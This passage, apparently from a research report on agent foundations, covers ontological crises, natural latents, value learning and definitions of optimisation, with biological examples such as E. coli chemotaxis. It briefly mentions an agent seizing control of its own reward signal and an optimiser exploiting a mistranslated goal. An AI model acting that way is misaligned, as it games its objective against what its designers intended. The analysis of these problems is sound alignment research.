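Asking her doesn't solve this problem. In the post's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low when its news broadcasts show mass graves, but doesn't notice massacres that the pictures leave out. The AI learns that she prefers massacres to stay out of the news. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to predict their consequences, and some actions may not fit into her model of the world. For example, someone who lived before modern science couldn't have fit genetic engineering into their model.

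### When an agent replaces its own model

The same problem arises when a single agent finds a better model than the one used to define its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the definition no longer applies.

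An agent such as AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only its percepts, which don't change when its model does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. The people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

His alternative is to translate the old goal. Both models have a finite set of hidden states, and both use the same actions and observations. For model $i$, a matrix $T_i^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and a matrix $A_i$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. A map $\varphi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and $\psi$ goes the other way. The agent chooses the pair that minimises

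$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi\big),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the columns. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both observation terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows his description in words.) The first term is small if we can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating into the old one, predicting there and translating back. The second is small if translated states lead to the same observations. The other two terms make the same demands in the opposite direction. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that $\varphi$ maps it to.

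De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A program that improved random starting maps step by step got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this $\varphi$:

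| | new 1 | new 2 | new 3 | new 4 | new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **old 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **old 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **old 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **old 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end of the old corridor corresponds to the right end of the new one, so the agent goes where we would expect.

A goal about the third cell is harder. The table gives new cell 4 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of 0.496, so the agent would stand in new cell 4, next to the right end. In the old corridor, the third cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left. If the designer meant "two steps from the left", the agent should stand in new cell 3. The structure of the old model doesn't show which description mattered, because both fit the same cell.

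De Blanc says that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This overstates the result for the middle cell, which is recovered only 28% of the time. He also calls the method ad hoc and points out that it would be too slow for large models. The method doesn't cover an agent that gains a new sensor.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a crisis in which the old goal has no obvious translation. Alice has a utility function over three-dimensional worlds and discovers that the world has four dimensions. She is more likely to get confused and start thinking about what she should want now than to gain infinite utility from all the three-dimensional slices. The post treats her goal as conditional on the world having three dimensions, and predicts that agents with such goals will cope better with a crisis. It also notes that people kept acting after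 they discovered that they were made of atoms, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they still wanted the same things.

### Goals about natural latents

Natural latents would help with de Blanc's temperature goal. Let $X_1$ be a large batch of measurements from the left half of a container of gas and $X_2$ a batch from the right half. Suppose the classical and quantum models predict these measurements equally well. Temperature, $\Lambda$, is approximately a natural latent over the two batches. The quantum model may use quite different latents $\Gamma$, but if these fully explain the interaction between the two halves, then temperature is approximately a function of them, $\Lambda\approx g(\Gamma)$, by the theorem on natural latents. The function $g$ is the translation we need, so the agent can go on pursuing its goal by maximising $u(g(\Gamma))$.

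Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same condition to check whether a concept is likely to survive into future theories. The condition would guarantee the kind of continuity that general relativity has with Newtonian gravity.

The theorem gives no such guarantee for a goal about a single molecule. Suppose the agent wants one molecule in the left half to move fast. Measurements from the right half give almost no information about that molecule beyond the temperature, so a new theory can explain everything the two halves have in common without including the molecule. The theory might still contain some successor to it.

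With approximate latents, we can bound the average utility lost to mistranslation. By a standard inequality, the best guess at $\Lambda$ given $\Gamma$ is wrong with probability at most half of $H(\Lambda\mid\Gamma)$, measured in bits. If 0.02 bits of uncertainty remain, the guess is wrong at most 1% of the time. For utilities between 0 and 1, the average loss is then at most 0.01. If one particular mistake reduces utility by 1,000, the average loss can be as high as 10.

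How much this helps with trees and friends depends on how many traces they leave. Nearly any leaf is enough to identify a tree's species. A friend's happiness is harder to judge, because she may be forcing a smile, and neither her face nor her voice is enough alone. Larger samples help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias as two batches of 500, because their bound on the error grows with the number of separate observations. Both batches should give nearly the same estimate of the bias. Similarly, a month of conversations with a friend might tell us nearly as much about her general mood as another month would. But if we care about how she felt on one particular afternoon, we are closer to the case of the single molecule.

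### A strong optimiser changes the distribution

The following argument is this report's own. The theorem applies to two models that assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$, but an agent with a goal acts on the gas, which changes those probabilities. Temperature was a natural latent because the two halves of the gas almost always had the same temperature. As long as they did, "the left half is hot", "the right half is hot" and "the gas is hot on average" all described the same goal.

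Suppose the agent gains 3 units of utility if the gas is hot, and loses 1 for heating each half and 0.2 for inserting an insulating partition between the halves. Its translated goal happens to depend only on the temperature of the left half. Heating all the gas gives it $3-2=1$. Inserting the partition and heating only the left half gives it $3-1.2=1.8$, so it does that and leaves the right half unheated, even though the original goal was to make all the gas hot.

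The theorem still holds here. If the halves used to disagree one time in a million, that added only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty, which is within any reasonable tolerance. But an agent that can build partitions can make them disagree every time. This problem doesn't affect an ordinary thermostat's goal, because the thermostat can't cause the disagreement.

We could also require that the two models agree about the effects of every available action, and that the latent stay natural under each action. The temperature of the gas as a whole would then fail the test if partitioning the gas were an available action, and the goal would have to specify the desired temperature of each half. We would also need a single translation $g$ for all the actions, since applying the theorem to each action separately might give a different $g$ each time.

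This bears on a disagreement about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, takes the law to mean that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. *The Plan − 2023 Version* replies that the trouble comes from approximations that break down in new conditions, not from approximation as such. If $v$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true utility $u$ everywhere, and option $b$ maximises $v$, then for any other option $c$

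$$u(b)\ge v(b)-\varepsilon\ge v(c)-\varepsilon\ge u(c)-2\varepsilon,$$

so optimising $v$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The reply is correct, but "everywhere" is a lot to ask. The bound for natural latents is an average over normal conditions, so it doesn't supply an $\varepsilon$ that still holds once the partition is in place.

*The Plan − 2023 Version* offers mutual information as a concept that survives optimisation. An eavesdropper may be able to use higher-order statistics to extract a device's internal signals from radio emissions that are merely uncorrelated with them, but no analysis of the emissions can recover the signals if the mutual information is zero. This assumes that the eavesdropper only listens. Heating the device or altering its power supply may change the joint distribution and make the mutual information nonzero.

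### Love and humour

In 2025 John Wentworth restated a plan to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then direct the AI's search towards it. A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for human minds but much less so for minds built differently. The commenter added that how people extend their values to new situations also depends on how their minds are built, so an AI that had learned our present concepts might still extend them differently.

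Even some ordinary words have this difficulty. Nobody says that a pinch of salt contaminated the chips if it made them delicious, because contamination is bad by definition. What counts as bad here depends on a process in the speaker's brain, shaped by a lifetime of experience, and we may not be able to describe this badness briefly in terms of chips and salt.

The theory of natural latents allows a partial reply. An observer could try to predict what one half of a large audience will laugh at from the laughter of the other half. The two halves are connected through a shared sense of humour, and each is large enough to nearly determine it. Humour could therefore be a natural latent over audiences, even for an observer without a sense of humour. A concept can depend on one kind of mind and still leave a clear pattern in a world that contains many such minds. But this reply covers only what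 audiences have in common, and only for jokes like the ones they have already heard, so it doesn't answer the point about new situations, which seems to me the stronger half of the objection.

### Values as something to estimate

So far, the person's utility function has been fixed and only the world has been uncertain. In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proposed a model in which people are also uncertain about their own values and learn about them from experience. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* sets out its main ideas. In this model, the brain treats reward signals, such as pleasure or disgust, as evidence about what the person values. The person has explicit beliefs about her values, and reward only informs those beliefs, whereas standard reinforcement learning treats reward as the thing to maximise. The post credits Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt with an idealised version called *value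 reinforcement learning*, which they designed to stop an agent like AIXI from taking control of its own reward signal.

If $r$ is the record of rewards so far and $v$ a candidate utility function, we can write the resulting choice rule as

$$EU(a)=\sum_{v}P(v\mid r)\sum_{\lambda}P\big(\lambda\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a)\big)\,v(\lambda).$$

The values are now another latent variable. The post compares them to an object in a computer-generated video. The object exists only on the screen, but we can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. A person's values are real in this sense if her reward signals are much easier to compress when we treat them as products of one consistent valuation. This is an empirical claim, and according to the post, sceptics would be right if rewards did not compress this way.

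The model distinguishes misleading rewards from informative ones. Suppose someone takes a pill and feels a rush of pleasure. She initially thought it 1% likely that she values the pill for itself. If she does, the pill would produce a rush 90% of the time, and otherwise 1% of the time. After the rush, the probability that she values the pill rises to 48%. Now suppose she also thought it 50% likely that the pill interferes with her reward signals, which would produce a rush 90% of the time. The probability then rises only to 1.9%, because interference would also explain the rush.

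It also distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Ageing and pregnancy alter people's rewards for long periods, so the shortest description of the record is that their values changed. By contrast, someone who thought she wanted power may find that she hates stepping on others to get it, and realise that she would always have hated doing so. In that case, only her beliefs about her values changed.

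A commenter tested this distinction with the example of rats that dislike salt until they are starved of it and then seek it out. The commenter asked whether the rats' values change or whether they always valued a healthy salt balance. The reply was that it depends on which description compresses the rewards better. Suppose a record covers 100 days, and the rule about salt balance takes 20 bits more to state than a simple like or dislike. Giving the date of one switch takes 6.6 bits, so "the rat's values changed" is the shorter description. Giving the dates of four switches takes about 22 bits, so "it values its salt balance" becomes shorter. Which description is shorter can therefore change as the record grows, even if the rat works the same way throughout.

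Other commenters doubted that people separate good evidence from bad as neatly as the model suggests. Some drug users say the drug is wonderful, not that it has hijacked their reward system. One commenter argued that the difference is whether people feel good or bad when they think of themselves pursuing the drug. The reply was that people's models of the world include themselves, so they can assign one value to the drug and another to pursuing it. Another commenter described a child who comes to enjoy dutiful work because her friends enjoy it, and who might have come to enjoy puzzles in a different family. Looking back, she may not know whether she endorses the influence, and she can't work that out from a compact description of her rewards.

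To apply the model to a physical system, we also have to know which of the system's variables are reward signals. In *E. coli*, the phosphate groups that track whether sugar is rising could be a reward, an observation or a step in choosing the next movement. The model has no rule for deciding between these.

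## Goals as states that a system steers towards

We can call a signal inside *E. coli* a reward only if we already have some idea of the cell's goal. Several definitions avoid this problem by referring only to the states a system ends up in. None of them requires a mind, and the first doesn't require a boundary around an agent either.

### A small target with many ways in

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it. For example, a sealed building site with builders, bricks and a blueprint tends towards a finished house, and if someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it. The system here is the whole site, so the definition doesn't require a boundary between the optimiser and the thing it optimises.

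Flint's smallest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by reducing $(x^2-2)^2$ step by step. With a step size of 0.05, its estimate goes from 1 to 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and settles at 1.414. If we overwrite the estimate with 2, the next estimate is 1.2 and it climbs back to 1.414. The program doesn't reach $\sqrt{2}$ from every number the computer can store, although Flint takes the basin to include them all. From −1 it settles at −1.414, from 0 it never moves, and from 10 it jumps to −186 and then diverges.

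A ball in a valley also qualifies, though only weakly. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a small ridge can stop it. If we add a robot that lifts the ball over ridges, the same target has a larger basin. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

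Biologists have long used similar ideas. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, a paper in the philosophy of biology, traces them to a 1943 account of purpose as negative feedback, in which signals about the distance to a goal adjust behaviour. Mathematicians call a target set of this kind an *attractor*.

Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target, a property he calls *retargetability*. We can't redirect the ball without reshaping the valley, but changing a few bits in the robot's memory would make the robot carry the ball uphill. A thermostat is retargetable too, because we can turn its dial. Warming its sensor slightly also changes the temperature the room settles at, whereas damaging the heater only stops the system from working. We can therefore get a rough idea of which parts a goal depends on by finding where small changes retarget the system.

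The previous section left open whether a thermostat's goal concerns the room or the thermometer. If we hold ice against the bulb, the controller overheats the room, so the system keeps restoring the reading rather than the room's temperature. But a controller whose goal was a comfortable room would do the same if the ice gave it a false reading. Flint's definition can't distinguish these cases, because it defines the target as wherever the system actually goes. Under this definition, a system can fail to reach its target after a large disturbance, but it can't be systematically mistaken about its target.

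### Smaller in which variables?

If we heat one end of a metal bar and leave it alone, its temperature evens out. The bar is an optimising system if we describe it by its temperatures, because it moves from a huge range of patterns to a single one, and does so again after we reheat one end. It is hardly one if we describe it atom by atom, because nearly all arrangements with the same energy have an even temperature, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint uses this reasoning to argue that the universe, as it runs down towards disorder, is at most a very weak optimising system.

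The ball has the same problem. If the exact laws of physics can be run backwards, two different states of a closed system cannot become the same state, so a million starting states lead to a million different final states. The ball's position becomes more predictable only because its energy spreads into the motion of many molecules. The target set is small only if we leave those molecules out of the description.

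*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) treats caring about some variables more than others as part of what it means to have preferences. Suppose a switch decides whether the world is saved, and we don't know its position. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but we have to move that bit somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. We gain from this because we care about the switch and not about the photon. Someone who cared equally about every variable could never gain anything by acting.

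A list of a cell's molecules doesn't show which variables matter. We can make a system look like a stronger optimiser by adding irrelevant variables to its description. If we describe a pendulum together with 1,000 memory bits that are reset to zero at every step, the basin becomes $2^{1000}$ times larger while the target stays the same size.

### Counting bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a measure of how narrow a target is. We rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take

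$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{\text{all outcomes}}{\text{outcomes at least as good}}.$$

Hitting the best of 1,024 outcomes gives 10 bits of optimisation power, and hitting the second best of eight gives 2. If a room could be at any of 32 whole-degree temperatures and the thermostat keeps it within the best two, that is 4 bits. If we widen the range to 64 temperatures, the same thermostat gets 5. *How to measure optimisation power* notes that it is unclear what a "random try" means here, which matters because the thermostat's score depends on the range we choose. When some outcomes are likelier than others, the score also depends on the probabilities we assign to what would have happened without the optimiser.

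Daniel Filan's example of a bottle cap shows that Yudkowsky's measure ignores whether a system returns to its target state after a disturbance. Suppose a bottle of water takes up half of a sealed chamber, and each molecule would otherwise be equally likely to be in either half. Keeping ten molecules in the bottle then counts as 10 bits of optimisation, and keeping half a litre in counts as about $1.7\times10^{25}$ bits. If we treat the cap as preferring the water inside, it is an extremely powerful optimiser by this measure. Under Flint's definition it isn't an optimiser, because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. This seems the better classification, though Flint's definition also excludes a guard who protects a chess position but wouldn't restore it once someone had moved a piece.

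Yudkowsky also answers the worry that we can invent preferences to fit any outcome. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, we could claim that a mind wanted exactly this string and achieved 30 bits of optimisation. But it takes about 30 bits to state which string the mind wanted, so the hypothesis doesn't shorten our description of what happened. We should attribute a preference only if doing so saves more bits than we need to state it. This is a good rule for choosing between explanations, but the saving depends on how well the observer could have predicted the system without mentioning preferences, as in Dennett's test.

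A commenter pointed out that a high score is not always evidence of an optimiser. If we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### Maximising utility by shortening a description

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects bits to expected utility. The background is a fact about codes. If we expect outcome $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the most economical code gives it a label $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits long, so that common outcomes get short labels. If outcomes actually occur with probabilities $p(x)$, the average label has length

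$$L(p,q)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x).$$

Normally we adjust the code to fit the world. Wentworth keeps the code fixed and lets the optimiser change the world so that its state gets a shorter label. The proof that this is equivalent to maximising expected utility takes three steps, for a finite set of outcomes:

1. Take any utility function $u$ and any positive number $\alpha$, and define $q(x)=2^{\alpha u(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $2^{\alpha u(x)}$ over all outcomes. These are proper probabilities, since none is negative and they add up to 1.
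2. The label for $x$ then has length $\log_2 Z-\alpha u(x)$, so better outcomes have shorter labels.
3. Averaging gives $L(p,q)=\log_2 Z-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p[u]$. Because $Z$ and $\alpha$ don't depend on the action, the action with the shortest average label is the one with the highest expected utility.

To go from a code to a utility function, we set $u(x)=\log_2 q(x)$.

The average length is also the sum of the entropy of the outcomes and their divergence from the model $q$, $L(p,q)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$. In the bacterium example, the bacterium finds sugar with probability 0.7 if it swims on and 0.5 if it tumbles. Sugar has utility 1 and no sugar has utility 0, so with $\alpha=2$ the model gives sugar a probability of 0.8. The last row of the table adds an imaginary option that always finds sugar.

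| | chance of sugar | entropy | divergence from model | average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swim on | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.92 bits |
| tumble | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.32 bits |
| certain sugar | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 bits |

Wentworth interprets the result to mean that a utility maximiser tries to make the world look like its model. This interpretation is correct only when the options have equal entropy. As the last row shows, certain sugar matches the model less well than swimming on does, even though it has the shortest label. Wentworth notes that we can always make the entropies equal by adding variables that the model ignores. Any randomness that no longer affects the sugar then still appears somewhere in the description, much like Yudkowsky's photon.

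These bits are also less informative than they look because they depend on the choice of $\alpha$. For the same cell with the same preferences, swimming on saves 0.4 bits over tumbling when $\alpha=2$ and 0.8 bits when $\alpha=4$. When utility has no upper limit, as with someone who always wants more paperclips, $Z$ may be infinite, in which case only differences between label lengths make sense.

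Bits don't measure effort either. A commenter imagined a wall with ten rows of ten pigeonholes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the bottom row and filling the top row are equally narrow targets, about 44 bits each when measured against all possible arrangements, but filling the top row takes more lifting. Wentworth replied that energy is limited and could have gone towards other goals, so a full account would have to include the rest of the world.

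Another commenter showed that the quantity being minimised is one of the two terms in Friston's *expected free energy*, which represents preferences as a probability distribution. Wentworth had already guessed that Friston might have had the idea first. The equivalence gives us a new way to write a utility function, but it doesn't help us work out which utility function describes a physical system's goals, because even a function invented to fit a rock has a corresponding $q$.

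### Targets at a distance

Wentworth (2022), in *Optimization at a Distance*, restricts targets to things far away from the system that optimises them. This excludes a rock that "wants" to do whatever it does, since it optimises only its own behaviour. "Far" means, as in the Telephone Theorem, that many layers of intermediate variables lie between the system and its target. When someone plans a party weeks ahead, each moment between the planning and the party is a layer. Wentworth compares optimisation at a distance to an array of small antennas whose separate signals add up to one strong beam.

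This connects goals with the abstract summaries used to define the boundary. Only a summary of what the agent does passes through the layers, so a distant goal can depend on the agent's behaviour only through that summary. The summary leaves out how air molecules jostle against a person's hair, because that makes no difference to the party. The same restriction helps with the choice of variables. The 1,000 memory bits that we attached to the pendulum don't affect anything distant, so clearing them no longer counts as optimisation.

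There is an obvious objection. Any goal about a distant outcome $X$ gives the agent an equivalent goal about its own actions,

$$u'(a)=\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(a)],$$

so the distinction between near and far might seem empty. Wentworth answers that the conversion need not work in the other direction, though he doesn't prove it in the post. A simple argument fills part of the gap. If two actions have the same effect on $X$, every distant goal must give them the same value of $u'$. A goal that rewards one exact pattern of vibrations in a rock, and no other pattern with the same distant effects, therefore has no distant equivalent.

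This doesn't exclude every rock. A boulder in a stream diverts the water for a long way, so we could say that its goal is to send the water there. Wentworth tells a commenter that distance is only a necessary condition, and that the optimisation must also survive changes in the environment. If we dig a new channel, a beaver might restore the old flow, but the boulder does nothing to restore it.

Noise also limits how much a system can achieve at a distance. Suppose a switch would otherwise be on or off with equal probability. Setting it to "on" is 1 bit of optimisation, measured as the divergence from what would have happened. If each layer passes on the setting correctly only nine times in ten, the divergence shrinks from layer to layer, as the message faded in the whispering game. No noisy layer can increase it. Small actions can still have large effects when the conditions are already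 in place, as when someone presses a detonator. If the probability of a press would otherwise have been 1 in 1,024, the press itself already counts as 10 bits.

Another commenter asked about bacteria, since the chemicals they pursue are right next to them. Wentworth replied that a bacterium optimises its own *future* state, which is far in time from its present decision.

### How *E. coli* finds food

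An *E. coli* cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. Wentworth explains in the AXRP interview that measurements of a chemical gradient are very noisy at that size, so the cell has to track the concentration over time. It swims by rotating several flagella, each driven by a motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle and the cell *runs* roughly straight for about a second. When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, which points it in a more or less random direction.

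The cell steers only by changing how long it runs:

1. Receptor proteins on its surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as a sugar or an amino acid.
2. An enzyme attached to the receptors puts phosphate groups on a messenger protein. When the receptors bind attractant, the enzyme slows down.
3. The messenger, when it carries a phosphate, makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise. More attractant therefore means less active messenger, fewer tumbles and longer runs.
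4. Over the next few seconds, other enzymes attach methyl groups to the receptors until the phosphate-adding enzyme is back at its usual activity.

The last step gives the cell a memory. The methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago and the receptors respond to the current concentration, so the enzyme's activity depends on the difference between the two. In a uniformly rich solution, the cell soon returns to its earlier tumbling rate. Wentworth's simplified account uses different chemistry, with phosphates on the sensors that increase with sugar, but the logic is the same. He calls it essentially a momentum algorithm.

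For a one-dimensional example, suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second, its runs up the gradient last 1.2 seconds, and its runs down the gradient last 1 second. One run of each kind moves it 4 micrometres up the gradient in 2.2 seconds, an average of 1.8 micrometres per second. This is less than a tenth of its swimming speed, but it is enough for the cells in a dish to gather around a sugar cube.

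By Flint's definition, the dish is an optimising system whose target is the set of states in which the cells are near the sugar. But the enzyme inside each cell also returns to its usual activity after a disturbance, so the states with that activity are a second target. A biologist would say that the steady activity is a means of finding food, but Flint's definition doesn't distinguish goals from means.

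### How much the cell knows

In *Escherichia coli chemotaxis is information limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino, Machta and Emonet measured how much information an *E. coli* cell gets and how well it uses it. They first derived the highest speed at which any cell could climb a gradient, given the rate at which it acquires information. They then modified cells so that the activity of the signalling pathway showed up as changes in fluorescent light. In single cells, they recorded how the pathway responded to small changes in concentration and how much it fluctuated when the concentration was constant, which together determine the information rate. Finally, they tracked cells swimming in a small chamber with a steady gradient to measure how fast they climbed it.

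The cells would need 1 bit of information to be sure whether they were swimming up or down, but they made their decisions with much less. Some of the information was irrelevant to climbing, and some was lost between the signalling pathway and the motors. Even so, the cells climbed at speeds within a factor of two of the theoretical limit.

A sensor needs to supply only about 0.01 bits per reading to get the direction right 56% of the time, and about 0.04 bits to get it right 62% of the time. Doubling the advantage over guessing, from 6 to 12 percentage points, therefore takes about four times the information. When information is this scarce, an ideal cell could climb at half the maximum speed with about a quarter of the information. Coming within a factor of two of the maximum speed is therefore impressive, but a cell that does so may still be wasting much of its information.

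In a follow-up, *Escherichia coli do not count single molecules* (2024), the same group investigated why the cell gets so little information. They calculated how much a perfect sensor could learn by registering every molecule that arrives at the receptors, and found that the real pathway encodes about a hundred times less. The random arrival of molecules is therefore not the main limit on the cell's information, although biophysicists had often suggested that it was, and that bacteria sense about as well as physics allows. *E. coli* still makes good use of the information it does get.

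These experiments are probably the best evidence that a bacterium can be treated quantitatively as an agent. But the researchers chose the goal of climbing the gradient before they measured anything. The attractant was methyl-aspartate, which binds to the receptor for the amino acid aspartate, and the cells performed close to the limit even though they can't use it as food. The measurements therefore don't show whether the cell's goal is to find food or only to have its receptors occupied.

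### Bubbles

A sceptic might say that a vapour bubble in boiling water seeks volume just as a bacterium seeks sugar. A bubble in superheated water grows once it exceeds a critical size, and resumes growing if we squeeze it slightly. Bubbles above the critical size form a basin, and their growth survives small disturbances, so the bubble satisfies Flint's definition about as well as the ball in the valley does.

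One difference between the bacterium and the bubble is that the bacterium can be retargeted. If we changed a single signalling protein so that rising sugar caused tumbling instead of preventing it, the bacterium would swim away from sugar, and the rest of its machinery would work as before. No comparably small change inside a bubble would make it settle at a different volume. The bacterium also records past sugar concentrations and acts on that record, while a bubble responds only to present pressures and temperatures. These are differences in mechanism, which the idea of moving towards a target doesn't include.

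Watson, in an essay in *Biological Theory*, associates goal-directed behaviour with delayed gratification, in which a system gives up short-term gains for larger ones later. By this more demanding standard, a bubble and a bacterium look more alike. A bubble trapped under a ledge never sinks to get around it. A bacterium behind a barrier may get around it after enough random tumbles, but it isn't giving up sugar now to get more later.

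*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues that even an impressive feedback system may not be an agent if natural selection produced the rule that connects its inputs to its behaviour. On this view, an organism does not cause such behaviour, just as a robot lawnmower does not cause its own. Bacteria can still be agents, and chemotaxis is one of the paper's examples, but their agency lies in choices that selection leaves open, where the organism has to weigh several goals. The objection is fair if "agent" means the ultimate source of an action. It matters less for identifying what a system is steering towards, since a thermostat set to 20 °C has the same target regardless of who set it.

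### A self as large as its goals

The biologist Michael Levin defines a self by the goals it pursues, whereas the usual approach is to identify an agent first and then ask what it wants. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he defines the boundary of a self as the limit, in space and time, of the events it can measure, model and try to affect. This can be drawn as a region on a diagram with distance on one axis and time on the other. The region extends only as far as the states that the system works towards, though its senses may reach much further.

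A bacterium can work towards states within the next few seconds and perhaps a tenth of a millimetre. A dog can work towards things in its neighbourhood later today, and a person can work towards a state of the world that will exist only after she dies. A group of cells can also have larger goals than any of its members. When someone cuts a flatworm in two, each half regrows what is missing and stops when it reaches its target, the shape of a whole worm, which no single cell can have.

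Levin thinks that electrical signals between cells make such goals possible. Cells connected by *gap junctions*, small channels through which ions and molecules pass, share signals so directly that one cell can't easily distinguish its own from its neighbour's. In a 2017 experiment, Durant and colleagues in Levin's laboratory briefly disrupted these connections in pieces of flatworm, and some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these two-headed worms again in plain water, the worms regrew two heads, although their genes were unchanged. In Flint's terms, the treatment retargeted the system, because it changed the shape at which regrowth stops without destroying the ability to regrow.

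In Levin's account of cancer, the boundary between an agent and its environment can move. A cell that loses its electrical connections to its neighbours stops contributing to the organ's goals and pursues those of a single cell, treating the rest of the body as its environment. Its membrane does not change, so neither does any Markov blanket we place there. In tadpoles, Levin's laboratory reduced the number of tumours caused by human cancer genes by changing the voltage across the cells' membranes. This supports the claim that electrical signals matter, but it is weaker evidence that the boundary of the agent moves, because the result could also be predicted by assuming only that cells with this voltage divide less.

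The definition seems circular, because to measure the scale of a system's goals we must already know which system we mean. Flint's definition lets us avoid this by looking for target sets in a whole region before dividing it up. We could then identify the self as whatever parts the correction depends on, but this includes too much. In another of Filan's examples, a person working to earn money would stop if her liver failed, yet it's odd to call the liver a money-maker, and the same argument would add the oxygen in the room. Flint concludes that there is often no answer to which part does the optimising. Looking only for the parts where a small change *redirects* the system would exclude the liver and the oxygen, but it would also exclude the battery of the robot that lifts the ball, which is surely part of the robot.

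### Scrambling what a system knows

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert propose a test that doesn't require anyone to name a goal, in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018). They ask which of a system's information about its surroundings helps it to go on existing. Let $X$ be the system, $Y$ its environment and $p(x_0,y_0)$ the probability of their starting states. The test has four steps:

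1. Let the two evolve for a time $\tau$ and measure the system's *viability*, defined as minus the entropy of its state, $-H(X_\tau)$. The idea is that an organism has far fewer ways of being alive than of being dead, so low entropy is a sign of survival.
2. Start again from $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$, which leaves the system and the environment individually as they were but destroys every correlation between them.
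3. The loss of viability is the value of the information.
4. Try scrambling only part of the information, and find the smallest amount that keeps viability at its original level. This amount is the *semantic information*.

Suppose food is equally likely to be on an animal's left or right, and equally likely to be in a red or blue box. The animal remembers both the side and the colour, so it has 2 bits of information about its environment. It goes to the remembered side, and survives with probability 0.9 if the food is there and 0.1 if it isn't. Suppose there is one way to be alive and 1,024 equally likely ways to be dead. The entropy of the animal's final state is then 1.5 bits. If we scramble its memory, it survives only half the time, and the entropy rises to 6 bits. If we scramble only its memory of the colour, its chance of survival and the entropy stay the same. The animal therefore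 has 1 bit of semantic information, since remembering the colour doesn't help it survive.

A boulder looks much less like an agent by this test than it did by the Markov blanket test. The temperature of its core is correlated with the weather, but scrambling that correlation doesn't change how long the boulder lasts, so it has no semantic information. For a bacterium, we have to scramble the correlation between its memory and the concentration continuously. Destroying its memory once would have little effect on its survival, because it measures the concentration again within seconds. Kolchinsky and Wolpert have a second version of the test for information that a system acquires over time.

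In *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), Sowinski and colleagues tried this version on a simulated forager. They made its food sensor gradually noisier and recorded its expected lifetime. The forager lived almost as long as before until the noise reached a certain level, beyond which its lifetime fell sharply. It therefore needed only part of its information to live almost that long. A similar experiment on *E. coli* could show how much of the little information it gathers matters for survival, which can't be learned from climbing speeds alone.

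The test has trouble with systems whose goal isn't survival. A thermostat lasts as long with a scrambled reading as with a correct one, so by this test it has no semantic information, unless the test runs long enough for its owner to throw it away for not working. A salmon uses information about its surroundings to swim upriver, where it spawns and dies. Scrambling that information might well prolong its life, but a biologist would say that the salmon had failed. We could measure the survival of the salmon's lineage instead, but that would change both the system and the goal.

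Kolchinsky and Wolpert also need to know what $X$ is before scrambling anything. They suggest trying many ways of dividing the world, at many timescales, and looking for those that give the most semantic information. We can calculate this score for any division without knowing which one is right, so the method isn't circular. But the score is biased towards large systems. If two animals forage independently and each has 1 bit of semantic information, the pair has 2 bits when treated as a single system, so it scores higher than either animal. Watson's essay suggests a possible correction, which is to ask whether a whole can solve problems that its parts can't solve separately. By this test, a flatworm's cells would count as a single system but the two foragers wouldn't.

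## Markets as agents without a single utility function

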